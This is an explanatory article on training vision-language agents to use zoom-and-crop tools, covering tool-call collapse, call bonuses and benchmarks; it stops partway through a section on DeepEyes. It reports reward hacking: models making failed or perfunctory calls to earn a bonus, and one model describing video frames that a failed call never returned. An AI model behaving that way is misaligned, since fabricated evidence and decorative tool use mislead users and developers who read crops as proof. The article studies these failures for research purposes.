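# Perfunctory tool use in AI agents that zoom and crop images

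## How zoom-and-crop agents work and what perfunctory tool use means

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Some of these models can also call a zoom tool, a function that takes the coordinates of a box, cuts that part out of the image, usually enlarges it, and adds the result to the model's context as a new image. Developers teach models to use the tool mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers want the model to be able to answer questions about details that are hard to make out in the full picture, like the number on a distant bus.

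This training often goes wrong in one of two ways. Some models stop calling the tool, while others call it on nearly every question but would give the same answers whatever the crop showed. A call whose result doesn't affect the answer is called perfunctory, or "decorative" in some papers. Most of the published evidence on both outcomes comes from open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much larger commercial systems.

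### Why small details disappear

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into tokens. The language part of the model processes these tokens alongside the tokens for words and never receives the pixels themselves. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the patches are 14 pixels wide and the model merges each block of four, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. The newer Qwen3-VL has larger patches and uses 784 tokens for the same image, according to the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025).

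Suppose a user gives a model a street photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and asks, "What colour is the small sign over the bakery door?" The sign is 40 pixels wide and 30 high. Qwen2.5-VL would divide the photograph into more than 10,000 tokens. The sign would cover the area of about one and a half tokens, probably spread over several that also contain brickwork. If the software halves the photograph's width and height to save computation, the sign shrinks to less than half a token.

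Wu and Xie (2023) pointed out in *V\** that many vision encoders were trained on images only 224 or 336 pixels on a side, and that deployed systems often shrink larger images before encoding them. Shrinking images saves computation. If an image's width and height both grow by a factor of α, the number of patches grows by α², and the computation for standard attention, which compares every patch with every other, grows by α⁴.

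A crop gets around this by using more tokens for one area. When the tool cuts a box of 120 by 90 pixels around the sign and enlarges it to 1,120 by 840, the sign alone covers about 130 tokens. If the software had shrunk the photograph and the tool cuts from the original file, the crop also gives the model pixels it had not received before. If the software did not shrink the photograph, enlarging the crop adds no information but spreads the same pixels over many more tokens.

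*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an enlarged crop helps models answer questions about text in photographs. The researchers sorted the questions by how much of the image the relevant text filled. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, answered 51% correctly when the text filled at least 5% of the image and 39% when it filled less than 0.5%. When the researchers gave the model an enlarged crop of the right place along with the original image, accuracy rose to 70% on the small-text questions but only to 57% on the large-text ones. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading commercial models, went from 66% to 76% on small text and from 69% to 72% on large. The model and the questions stayed the same, so the gain must come from the crop. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an agent achieves, because the researchers used the known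 location of the answer to place the crops.

The same study found that, in most layers, the models' attention was stronger in the correct box than in other boxes of the same size in the image. It was about as strong when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so these models had often located the text but could not read it. That is a good starting point for a zoom tool, although attending to a place is a different skill from writing down its coordinates.

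### One rollout, turn by turn

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, any tool calls with the crops they return, and the answer. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. A system prompt describes the tool and its one required argument, a list of four numbers for the top-left and bottom-right corners of the crop box. The model can also add a label for the object it wants to inspect. The prompt tells the model to think first, call the tool if needed, and then answer.

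With the bakery photograph, the model starts from the image and the question. It writes some reasoning, perhaps that the sign hangs over a door on the right and is too small to judge, and then a tool call with the box [2900, 610, 3020, 700]. Generation pauses while ordinary software cuts out that region and appends the crop to the context. The model then resumes, writes that the sign in the crop is green with white letters, and answers "green". It could also have asked for another crop before answering. DeepEyes allowed up to six zooms per rollout.

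The original photograph stays in the context throughout. Zheng and colleagues define the state at each step as all the text and images so far, and the model produces its next token from all of it. The model can therefore answer without using the crop, by relying on the blurry sign in the original photograph, its own earlier text, or general expectations about bakery signs.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote. The model did not write the crop, so the training loss skips the crop's tokens. Zheng and colleagues mask these tokens during reinforcement learning, and *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of mask in an earlier stage, when the model trains on example rollouts. The crop still affects training indirectly, because the words after it depend on it, but training directly adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning,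 the decision to call the tool, the coordinates and the answer.

### Reward and GRPO

In the simplest version, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, train with exactly this reward and nothing else. The usual algorithm for turning rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares each one with the group's average:

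advantage of a rollout = its reward − the mean reward of its group

The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in a rollout if that rollout's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Ma and colleagues sample 8 rollouts per question and Zheng and colleagues sample 16, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the bakery sign is in fact green.

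| What the model does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooms on the sign and reads the colour from the crop | green | 1 | +0.25 |
| Guesses green, zooms on the sign, keeps the guess whatever the crop shows | green | 1 | +0.25 |
| Guesses green without zooming | green | 1 | +0.25 |
| Zooms on the awning next door and reports its colour | blue | 0 | −0.75 |

The mean reward is 0.75. The three correct rollouts each get an advantage of +0.25, whether the model read the crop, ignored it or never asked for one, because the reward depends only on the answer. Each advantage applies to the whole rollout, so the model also becomes more likely to repeat the pointless tool call from the rollout where it ignored the crop. If all four answers had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

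### From o3 to the open models

Before 2025, systems that searched an image mostly followed a fixed procedure. In Wu and Xie's system, a language model listed the objects it needed, and a separate search model repeatedly split the image into quarters until it found them. *InSight-doc* (2026) describes the early systems as typically limited to a single, rigid round of search.

The present line of work starts with OpenAI's *Thinking with images*, a post of 16 April 2025 about the models o3 and o4-mini. These models could crop, zoom into and rotate a user's image while reasoning, without a separate specialised model. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V\*, a test of small details in large photographs. The post also warned that the models may make redundant or unnecessary tool calls, and that they could misread an image even after the right tool call. OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT.

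OpenAI did not disclose how the training worked. Open reproductions followed from May 2025, beginning with DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. *LogT* (2026) compared its method with open zoom models, all of which were built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had zooming as their only image tool. This makes the results easy to compare, but it also means that much of what researchers know about zoom agents is based on one model.

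The other common starting point is Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL had no explicit training on crop-and-zoom before its release, whereas Qwen3-VL did. This difference matters when interpreting almost any result in this field. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on about 10,000 examples, mostly simple two-turn questions, and then used reinforcement learning. The team used the resulting model to help generate about 120,000 longer interactions for training Qwen3-VL.

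During reinforcement learning, the team rewarded correct answers and, separately, reasoning that a second model judged to have interpreted the tool's output correctly. In early experiments, the models made a single tool call whatever the task required, which was enough to earn both rewards. The team then added a third reward for matching an estimated number of calls. This evidence comes from a major developer's own training runs, but it shows only that the models called the tool by habit. The report does not show whether they made any use of the crop, so the calls may not have been perfunctory in the strict sense.

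### The benchmarks

Three sets of test questions come up often. One is V\*, which Wu and Xie built from 191 photographs averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. Of its 191 multiple-choice questions, 115 are about an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and 76 are about the relative position of two objects. People score 99% on it. Random guessing gets 36%, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model saw anything. Because the set is so small, one question is worth half a percentage point, and the sampling error for a model near 90% is about two points, which is as large as many of the differences between published methods.

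Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced HR-Bench in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*. They wrote questions for 200 images of roughly 8K resolution, half about a single object and half about the relative positions of objects. For the 4K version, they cropped the same images around the relevant objects, which leaves less to search through. They asked each question several times with the answer options in rotated order and averaged the results, so that a model couldn't score higher by favouring one letter. People scored 87%, and the best model at the time scored 63%.

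VisualProbe appeared later in 2025 with Mini-o3, another open zoom agent. It has cluttered scenes and is divided into easy, medium and hard splits. According to *Deep But Reliable* (2025), even people struggle to find the target (the object or region the question is about) in the hard split.

### Five ways a zoom can fail

"The model did not use the tool properly" can mean at least five things, which need different fixes. The bakery sign example is enough to distinguish them.

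The model may never call the tool and instead answer from the full photograph, where the sign is illegible. The call rate is the share of rollouts with at least one call. When it falls to about zero during training, researchers call this collapse. Missed calls are also frequent in models that still zoom. Ma and colleagues collected 370 questions that their Qwen2.5-VL model failed without the tool both before and after training, and that the trained model still failed with the tool available. It made no call in 271 of these. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the 271 by hand and judged that the model should have zoomed in on the image in 82 of them.

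The model may crop the wrong place, such as the awning next door. This was the most common problem among the other 99 questions, where the model did call the tool, and it affected 52 of them. In a case from Zheng and colleagues that is close to the running example, the model correctly guessed that an awning was green and zoomed in to check, but its second box moved off the awning onto something blue, and it changed its answer to match. A wrong crop also stays in the context after the model has moved on. *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026) tested the effect of this on Mini-o3 by deleting the turns spent on wrongly magnified regions and asking for a new answer, and reported improvements on VisualProbe.

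In other cases the crop is right but the model misreads it. For example, the enlarged picture clearly shows a green sign, but the model writes that the sign is blue. In 37 of Ma and colleagues' 99 questions, the crop held enough evidence for a human to answer, but the model still answered wrongly. In the remaining 10, the crop was in the right place but the target was still too small or ambiguous. Some of the 37 may not be misreadings, because a model that ignores a good crop can give the same wrong answer.

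In the strict sense, a tool call is perfunctory when the model ignores the crop. If its answer is already "green" before it zooms, it will still answer "green" afterward, even if the crop is replaced with a patch of sky. Su and colleagues ran into this when they asked GPT-4o to write example rollouts for training. In some of them, the zoom went wrong and GPT-4o still reached the correct answer through its text reasoning. They worried that a model trained on such examples would learn to ignore its crops, so they assembled the examples from a fixed template instead. Ignored crops are hard to count because the answer is often right. Accuracy scores can't identify those cases, and studies of wrong answers, like the hand-labelling by Ma and colleagues, leave them out.

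Finally, the model may zoom in on something that was already legible. If the bakery sign were 900 pixels wide, a crop of it would add no new information. Such a call is redundant but not necessarily perfunctory, because the model may still take the colour from the crop, even though it could have taken it just as well from the original photograph. The drawback is mostly extra computation, since an enlarged crop of 1,120 by 840 pixels adds 1,200 tokens to the context in Qwen2.5-VL.

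Papers often describe good tool use as "faithful", which causes confusion because the word covers three separate properties. Some authors mean that the crop contains the target. Others mean that the model describes the crop accurately. Others mean that the answer relies on the crop, so a different crop would have led to a different answer. A model can have any of these properties without the others. In the awning case, the answer changed with the crop, but the crop had missed the target. In a perfunctory call, the crop can contain the target and the model can describe it correctly even though the answer doesn't rely on the crop.

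This last combination is most likely to mislead a user. Someone who asks about the sign and gets back "green", along with an enlarged picture of a green sign, will take the picture as evidence for the answer. If the model guessed, the answer is still correct for this photograph. On another photograph the guess may be wrong, and the user will again see a crop of the right sign next to the answer, perhaps with a description that fits the guess better than the picture. A developer reading logs has a similar problem, since a call rate near 100% looks the same whether the model inspects its crops or only requests them.

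## Why agents stop calling the tool

In several training runs that rewarded correct answers, the model's use of the zoom tool fell to about zero even as its accuracy rose. Su and colleagues saw this while training Pixel Reasoner and called the cause a "learning trap". A model that is new to the tool uses it badly, so at first it is wrong more often when it zooms than when it answers directly. Many training questions also don't need a zoom, so the model can keep raising its score without getting better at zooming.

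### The arithmetic of the trap

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for one question. Four zoom, and one of them reaches the right answer. The other four answer directly, and three are right. Half the answers are correct, so the mean reward is 0.5. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The zooming rollouts average −0.25 and the direct ones +0.25. Training reinforces the one successful zoom, but the three failures outweigh it, so the model becomes less likely to zoom and has fewer zooms to learn from in the next round. If this continues, zooming disappears before the model has learned to do it well.

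The calculation works for any group. If a share q of the rollouts zoom, and p_zoom and p_direct are the shares of correct answers with and without a zoom, then:

average advantage of zooming = (1 − q) × (p_zoom − p_direct)

The total push on the call rate is roughly q(1 − q)(p_zoom − p_direct), where q is the fraction of rollouts that zoom, and p_zoom and p_direct are the accuracies with and without zooming. Its sign depends only on which strategy is more accurate now, even if zooming would become the better one with practice. The push is strongest when half the rollouts zoom and weak when almost all or almost none do, so a model that has nearly stopped zooming loses its last calls slowly but also has little chance of recovering. At a call rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no zoom, and the model can't learn from those groups that a zoom would have helped.

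Su and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a cropping tool for images and a frame-selection tool for videos. Before any training, the model called a tool in 20% of its rollouts. About 41% of those rollouts ran into an execution error, another 36% ended in a wrong answer, and only 23% were right. Rollouts that used text reasoning alone were right 50% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the model choosing to call the tools on harder questions, but the gap is about as large as it would need to be in many hypothetical examples for the model to learn to stop calling the tools.

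Easy questions make the problem worse. If all four direct answers are right and two of the four zooms fail, the mean reward is 0.75 and the average advantage for zooming is again −0.25. Even if every zoom had succeeded, zooming would only have tied with answering directly. On a question that needs a zoom, a model that zooms poorly may get all eight rollouts wrong, making every advantage zero. The model therefore learns to avoid the tool on easy questions, often gets no training signal from hard ones, and can carry the avoidance over to them.

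When Su and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-VL, the call rate fell from about 20% to zero. They appear to have given a small bonus for tool calls even in this run. The bonus was at most about 0.09, compared with 1 for a correct answer, so it could not make up for an accuracy gap of 0.26.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same outcome with the same base model, although its agent crops images by writing Python code. Rollouts that used code were correct less often than direct answers, and the model soon switched to reasoning only in text. Its average score on perception benchmarks still rose from 62.8 to 67.0, so a developer watching only the scores would have thought the run was a success.

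### What a cold start supplies

The usual response is a cold start, or supervised training on example rollouts before reinforcement learning begins. It is meant to get the model past the stage where most of its tool calls fail. Su and colleagues built 7,500 examples for this. 5,500 used a tool, and 2,000 answered in text alone so that the training would also include questions that don't need a tool.

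The easiest way to get such examples is to copy them from a stronger model. But GPT-4o sometimes answered correctly even when its zoom failed, so keeping only the rollouts with correct answers would not remove these failed zooms. A weaker model that learned from them to answer without a useful crop would be right less often than GPT-4o.

Su and colleagues' template avoids this by starting from questions for which the location of the evidence is already known. For the photographs, GPT-4o first picked out a small detail and wrote a question about it. The example rollout then follows a fixed order. For the bakery photograph, it would begin with GPT-4o's description of the whole street, followed by a standard line announcing a zoom on the sign and a crop at the known location. GPT-4o is given that crop and writes a description of the sign and the answer, so the text after the zoom is always based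 on the right part of the image.

The first crop is correct in only 30% of the image examples. In 20% it misses the target entirely, and in another 20% the first two crops both miss. In the remaining 30% the first crop contains the target but is far too large. The examples with wrong crops all continue to the correct one. During training, the researchers masked the tokens of the wrong calls, so the model learned how to continue after a bad crop without learning to produce one.

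Su and colleagues also trained a model with the bonus for tool calls but without these recovery examples in its cold start. It called the tools more often at first, but a growing share of the calls failed. The model increasingly ignored the results and answered from text, so it avoided collapse by making perfunctory calls. They print a similar case from a video question, where the tool returns an error message. The model writes that there was an issue with selecting frames, describes the scene from what it already has, and picks an answer.

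Even after the full cold start brought the call rate to about 55%, the rate fell to zero within 240 training steps when Su and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. Hou and colleagues' model also drifted toward text-only reasoning when they rewarded accuracy alone after a cold start.

The cold-start examples taught Su and colleagues' model to call the tools, but the benchmark scores suggest that it later called them less because, outside V\*, they weren't yet improving its answers overall. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 79.0% on V\*, up from 70.4% for the original Qwen2.5-VL, but it scored lower than the original on the other three benchmarks, which cover counting, infographics and video. With a bonus for calling the tools, it needed about 200 steps of reinforcement learning before its call rate began to climb. Without the bonus, it had almost stopped zooming by the time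 practice might have started to improve its answers.

The collapsed model scored 81.1% on V\*, against 84.3% for the version that kept zooming, a difference of about six questions. Averaged over the four benchmarks, collapse lowered the score by a modest 2.5 points. The collapsed model was still better than the model before reinforcement learning.

### Where collapse happens and where it doesn't

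Collapse can also affect a model that is already good at zooming. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) started from Mini-o3, which had gone through a cold start and reinforcement learning on visual search. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about 3D spatial relations, such as which of two objects a person is facing. The call rate fell from about 20% to 2% by step 80. Meanwhile, accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of this kind of reasoning, rose from 54.5% to 59.2%.

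The call rate collapsed even when Kim and colleagues took steps to reduce two biases against long rollouts. These biases could discourage zooming because rollouts with zooms are longer. The original GRPO favors short outputs, and some set-ups count a rollout as a failure if it runs out of turns. Kim and colleagues used a version of GRPO designed to reduce the first bias, and they excluded rollouts that ran out of turns from the calculation. They saw a similar fall with a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, and with a different agent that answered questions about medical images using tools such as text recognition and segmentation.

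It is less clear that the collapse did any harm here. When the researchers banned the tool from the start, the model reached 58.1%, about one point below the model that zoomed early and then stopped. They suggest that the early zooms acted as scaffolding, improving the model's reasoning even after it stopped zooming. One point is weak evidence, but a second comparison is stronger. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that favours varied outputs, accuracy reached 62.9% with the tool available, although the call rate still fell to 3%, and only 57.8% with the tool banned. So early access to the tool probably helped. But such scaffolding can replace zooming only where the full image contains enough information, and if the bakery sign is illegible in the full photograph, the model still needs the crop.

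The pattern also appeared in a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters, which increasingly answered without its tools while its training accuracy improved (*When Credit Turns Against Tools*, 2026). In *PyVision-RL*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the problem "interaction collapse" and describe it as common in multimodal agents.

Training doesn't always make agents stop calling the tool. Ma and colleagues trained two base models for 1,600 updates, rewarding only correct answers, with no cold start and no bonus, and neither model stopped. About 80% of their roughly 15,000 training questions came from collections of high-resolution visual questions. They report call rates only as curves, but their counts of useful calls show that both models were still using the tool at the end of training. Qwen2.5-VL got 82 test questions right after zooming but wrong without the tool, and Qwen3-VL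 got 187. The accuracy gained from such calls rose early and then levelled off for Qwen2.5-VL, but declined during training for Qwen3-VL.

The result for Qwen2.5-VL is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the learning trap. Before training, calling the tool made it fail about 40% of the questions it could answer without the tool, and let it answer only about 10% of those it couldn't. For Qwen3-VL, which had already trained on zooming, the figures were 16% and 41%. Qwen2.5-VL should therefore have been likely to stop calling the tool. The most likely reason it kept zooming is the choice of questions, since zooming has more potential to improve on a direct answer when images are high-resolution and targets are small. But Ma and colleagues' training also differed from Su and colleagues' in other ways, including its lack of video, so the comparison can't establish that the choice of questions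 was the cause.

Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* that the outcome can vary with model size. They gave a zoom tool, a Python interpreter and web search to three sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length before answering. The table shows how often the models called any of these tools before and after GRPO without a cold start.

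| Model size | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | VisualProbe (hard) | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 94.8% → 96.9% | 87.5% → 90.0% | 99.1% → 100% | 89.5% → 96.6% |
| 4 billion | 94.8% → 65.4% | 79.5% → 36.5% | 99.1% → 90.6% | 64.9% → 37.5% |
| 8 billion | 94.8% → 87.4% | 84.5% → 72.0% | 100% → 99.1% | 77.0% → 65.6% |

Surprisingly, the smallest model's call rate went up even though tools initially lowered its score on VisualProbe from 18% to 5%. The formula above may explain this. When nearly every rollout calls a tool, most groups contain no direct answer that could outscore the tool calls, so there is little pressure to stop.

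Training led the 4-billion-parameter model to drop many of its tool calls, including some that it needed as well as some it could do without. On MMSearch, a set of questions that require looking things up on the web, its call rate fell from 96% to 63% and its accuracy from 38% to 24%. On V\*, its accuracy rose by two points even though it made fewer calls.

### Resampling failed tool calls

When Kang and colleagues gave a model a cold start before GRPO, its call rate began at about 27% and stayed between 20% and 35% throughout GRPO. About a quarter of the cold-start examples had contained a tool call, so the model roughly kept the rate it had learned by imitation.

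The paper attributes the lack of growth to a shortage of successful tool calls. The model attempted each question in a group of eight rollouts. On about 40% of the questions where it tried a tool, every rollout that used one was wrong, compared with about 25% for rollouts without tools. When all the tool-using rollouts fail but some direct answers succeed, the tool calls get a negative advantage. If the direct answers fail too, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Part of the gap between 40% and 25% is probably because fewer rollouts used tools, and two or three rollouts are more likely to all fail than five or six. The effect on training is the same either way, because tool calls rarely succeed on these questions.

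Their remedy, AXPO, changes how training samples rollouts but not the reward for a correct answer. When all the tool-using rollouts for a question have failed, AXPO takes one and keeps its reasoning up to the start of the tool call. The model then writes four new versions of the call and everything after it. In the bakery example, it would keep the decision to zoom in on the sign and try four new boxes. AXPO prioritizes rollouts where the model was least confident about the original call, and the extra attempts can add at most 25% to the number of rollouts.

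Training compares the four new continuations with one another, which favors better boxes over worse ones. AXPO scores the reasoning that led to the call separately, treating the original rollout as correct if at least one of the four continuations is right. The model can then learn that calling the tool was a good idea even though its first attempt failed.

At each step, AXPO turned about 12% of the all-wrong sets of tool calls into sets with at least one success, and the call rate rose by 28 points over training. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% accuracy on the nine benchmarks, against 60.5% with ordinary GRPO after the same cold start. The gain was largest on the hard split of VisualProbe, where accuracy rose from 40.1% to 45.8%, while accuracy on V\* barely changed. On a subset of four benchmarks, doubling the number of ordinary rollouts raised the average from 51.9% to 52.4%,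 while AXPO reached 53.9% with a much smaller budget.

However, the method is biased toward calling the tool. Suppose each new continuation has a 25% chance of being right. At least one of four will then succeed 68% of the time, so the decision to call gets credit far more often than it would with a single continuation. Direct answers are not retried in this way. This may help explain why the 4-billion model called a tool in every rollout on V\* and HR-Bench. On DynaMath, a set of mathematics questions, its call rate rose from 28% with ordinary GRPO to 96% with AXPO, while its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4%. Like ordinary GRPO, AXPO gives full credit when the model ignores the crop and guesses correctly.

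## Rewards for calling the tool

Other researchers have tried to prevent collapse by rewarding tool calls instead of resampling failed ones. Pixel Reasoner used a call bonus, which is extra reward for calling the tool, whether or not the answer is right. DeepEyes used a conditional bonus, which a rollout earns only if it calls the tool and its final answer is right. Researchers still train models with each bonus as a baseline for newer methods. Either bonus can keep a model zooming, but the model can earn it without using what the tool returns.

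### Pixel Reasoner's fading bonus

Su and colleagues set two requirements for each training question. At least a certain share of the rollouts should call a tool, and no rollout should call one too often. They wrote both into the reward:

reward = correctness + α · max(H − call rate, 0) + β · min(N − number of calls, 0)

Correctness is 1 or 0, as before. The call rate here covers only the rollouts for one question, and H is the lowest rate the researchers want. The middle term is the call bonus, which only rollouts that call a tool receive. The last term penalizes rollouts that make more than N calls. Su and colleagues set H to 0.3, α to 0.5, β to 0.05 and N to 1, and sampled eight rollouts per question.

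If only one of the eight rollouts zooms in on the bakery sign, the call rate is 0.125 and that rollout receives a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875. If two rollouts zoom, each receives 0.025. If three zoom, the call rate is 0.375 and there is no bonus. Each call after a rollout's first reduces its reward by 0.05, so a rollout that needs three crops to find the sign loses 0.10, which is more than the largest possible bonus.

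The formula comes from Lagrangian relaxation, a way of turning constraints into a single objective, but Su and colleagues changed the standard version in two places. The standard version would subtract the same multiple of the shortfall in the call rate from all eight rollouts' rewards, and GRPO would cancel it out when it compared each rollout with the group's mean. Su and colleagues gave the bonus only to the rollouts that zoom, so it still affects the comparison. The standard version would also reward a rollout for making fewer than N calls. With N set to 1, this would reward not zooming at all, so they capped the last term at zero.

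The bonus adds one term to the earlier formula for the average advantage of zooming:

average advantage of zooming = (1 − q) × (p_zoom − p_direct + bonus)

When one rollout in eight zooms, training favours zooming unless it is at least 8.75 percentage points less accurate than answering directly. When two in eight zoom, the margin is only 2.5 points. This is far too small for an untrained Qwen2.5-VL, which was 26 points less accurate when it called the tool, but it could be enough for a model that has learned the basics from a cold start.

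The bonus has more influence when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. Correctness alone would then give every rollout an advantage of zero. If all eight are right and one of them zoomed, the bonus gives that rollout an advantage of +0.077 and the others −0.011. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is tiny here, so the advantages become about +2.6 and −0.4. A single right answer among seven wrong ones would also get +2.6. Even a very small bonus therefore produces a strong push toward zooming in these groups.

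The bonus breaks such ties only while one or two of the eight rollouts zoom, and many ties remained. In a run that didn't replay older rollouts, the share of questions on which all eight rollouts earned the same reward rose to 90%, and performance dropped sharply. Su and colleagues therefore stored rollouts from groups with unequal rewards and trained on some of them again.

With the bonus and the full cold start, the call rate fell during the first 50 steps, stayed roughly level for another 150, and then climbed to about 80%. The bonus can't explain most of that climb, since no rollout earns it on a question where three or more of the eight rollouts zoom. The bonus probably kept the model practising zooming until it produced enough right answers to be worthwhile without the bonus. In Su and colleagues' training curves, the gap in correctness between rollouts with and without tools narrowed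 as training went on, which fits this explanation.

The trained model called a tool on 79% of questions in V\*, the benchmark with the smallest targets. It also called one on 67% of video questions, 59% of infographic questions and 58% of counting questions.

The table below compares the full method with versions that lack one part of it. The averages are simple means of the four scores.

| Version | V\* | Counting | Video | Infographics | Average |
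|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| Cold start only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning without the bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without a cold start | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| Bonus, but no recovery examples in the cold start | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
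| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

The two versions that stopped calling tools still scored about four points higher on average than the original model, so most of the improvement came with reinforcement learning itself. The bonus added a smaller gain, but it raised scores on all four benchmarks.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, found a similar difference when they rebuilt the method in a new training framework, using the same training data and values of H, α, β and N. Their model scored 82.7% on V\* with the full reward and 78.8% with a reward for accuracy alone. Without the full reward, tool calls fell to zero within a few steps. The gap in scores is about seven questions, compared with about six in the original experiment. Two gaps of this size make it more likely that the bonus helps on V\*, but the second experiment was not an independent replication,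 because the two teams share several members.

In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues gave a web-search agent a flat bonus of 0.1 that did not fade for calling its tool, and its calls rose sharply during training. An agent that wrote database queries received no bonus and soon stopped running most of its queries before answering, because it could write the simple ones without checking them. The researchers attribute the difference to how much each task needs the tool, since web pages contain too much information for a model to memorise. The bonus may also have contributed, since only the search agent had one.

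### Earning the bonus with failed calls

Pixel Reasoner gives its bonus for attempting to use a tool, even if the attempt fails. On the bakery photograph, a model could ask for an invalid box, receive an error message, and then answer "green" from the full picture. If no other rollout called the tool, this one would earn 1.0875, compared with 1 for the same answer without the failed call.

Su and colleagues' model trained without recovery examples avoided collapse by collecting the bonus for superficial calls, which they describe as reward hacking. They noticed that its rollouts could contain error messages and still end in the right answer.

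A failed call can also lead the model to invent evidence. In an example from Su and colleagues, the model is asked about the order in which someone in a video arranges letters on a table. It requests a closer look at some frames and gets an error message. It then writes that the selected frames show the person preparing a salad and shuffling the letters, which now appear to be in a different arrangement, although the call had returned no frames. A reader who saw only this description would think the model had checked the video.

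Su and colleagues argue that their bonus prevents reward hacking because it fades as the model explores more. Their own experiment is evidence against this, because the model without recovery examples was also trained with the fading bonus. Fading only limits how much reward the model can get from useless calls. Once three of the eight rollouts call a tool, a failed call followed by a correct guess gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct direct answer. The bonus no longer rewards the useless call, but there is no penalty for it either, so a habit the model picked up early can persist.

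The failure rate stayed low for the version with recovery examples under the same reward, so the difference must come mostly from the cold start. The model without those examples scored worse than the collapsed model on all four benchmarks, averaging 72.9% against 75.0%. Perfunctory calls may therefore be worse than no calls, although the different cold-start data could explain part of this gap.

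### DeepEyes's conditional bonus

Zheng and colleagues addressed the problem by withholding the bonus from wrong answers. The DeepEyes reward is:

reward = accuracy + format + (tool bonus, if the answer is right and the rollout zoomed at least once)

The format term penalises badly structured output, such as an answer without the required tags. A rollout that zooms but gets the answer wrong receives no bonus.

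The software can also check that the tool returned an image. The training library ms-swift, whose implementation follows the official code of Zheng and colleagues, gives the bonus only if the answer is right and the context contains more than one image. The model can't earn the bonus with an invalid call, because an error message adds no image. But a crop of a patch of sky does add one, so it earns as much as a crop of the sign.

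Zheng and colleagues' paper gives the formula without the size of the bonus. Relax's *DeepEyes Example*, the documentation of an implementation in an open-source training framework, gives this score:

score = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format + 1.2 × tool reward

The format term is 0 for a well-formed rollout and −1 for a malformed one. In a well-formed rollout, a right answer earns 2.0 after a zoom and 0.8 without one, while a wrong answer earns 0 either way. The bonus is thus 1.5 times the reward for the right answer itself. The original training run may have used other weights, but *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used a large bonus when it trained a DeepEyes baseline, adding 1 for a right answer that used a tool. Pixel Reasoner's bonus was much smaller, at most 0.0875.

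A large conditional bonus can reverse the arithmetic of the learning trap. If b is the size of the bonus relative to the reward for a right answer, training favours zooming whenever:

p_zoom × (1 + b) > p_direct

In Relax's version, b is 1.5, so zooming earns a higher average score than answering directly if it is more than 40% as accurate. Su and colleagues' untrained Qwen2.5-VL was 47% as accurate with a tool as without one (23% against 50%). With Relax's weights, the same model would score about 0.46 on average with a tool and 0.40 without, so training would push it toward its tools.

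This may be partly why DeepEyes, which started from the same base model, did not need a cold start. The comparison is rough because Su and colleagues' figures include video questions and a second tool. Zheng and colleagues also filtered their photographic search questions, keeping only those the model could answer when given the correct crop.

A bonus this large must depend on the answer being correct. If every zoom earned the 1.2, a model that zoomed and guessed wrong would score 1.2, while one that answered correctly without zooming would score only 0.8.

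### Three stages of training

DeepEyes trained for 80 steps on about 47,000 questions. Roughly 47% were about small details in photographs, 30% about charts and other scientific figures, and 23% were reasoning problems such as arithmetic. According to the ms-swift documentation, the model had the zoom tool for the photographs and charts but not for the reasoning problems, which the software scored with a different function. The bonus therefore applied to about three-quarters of the questions.

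Zheng and colleagues tracked the model's behaviour on the photographic questions, for which they knew the target's location. They scored each crop box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't overlap.

They describe three stages:

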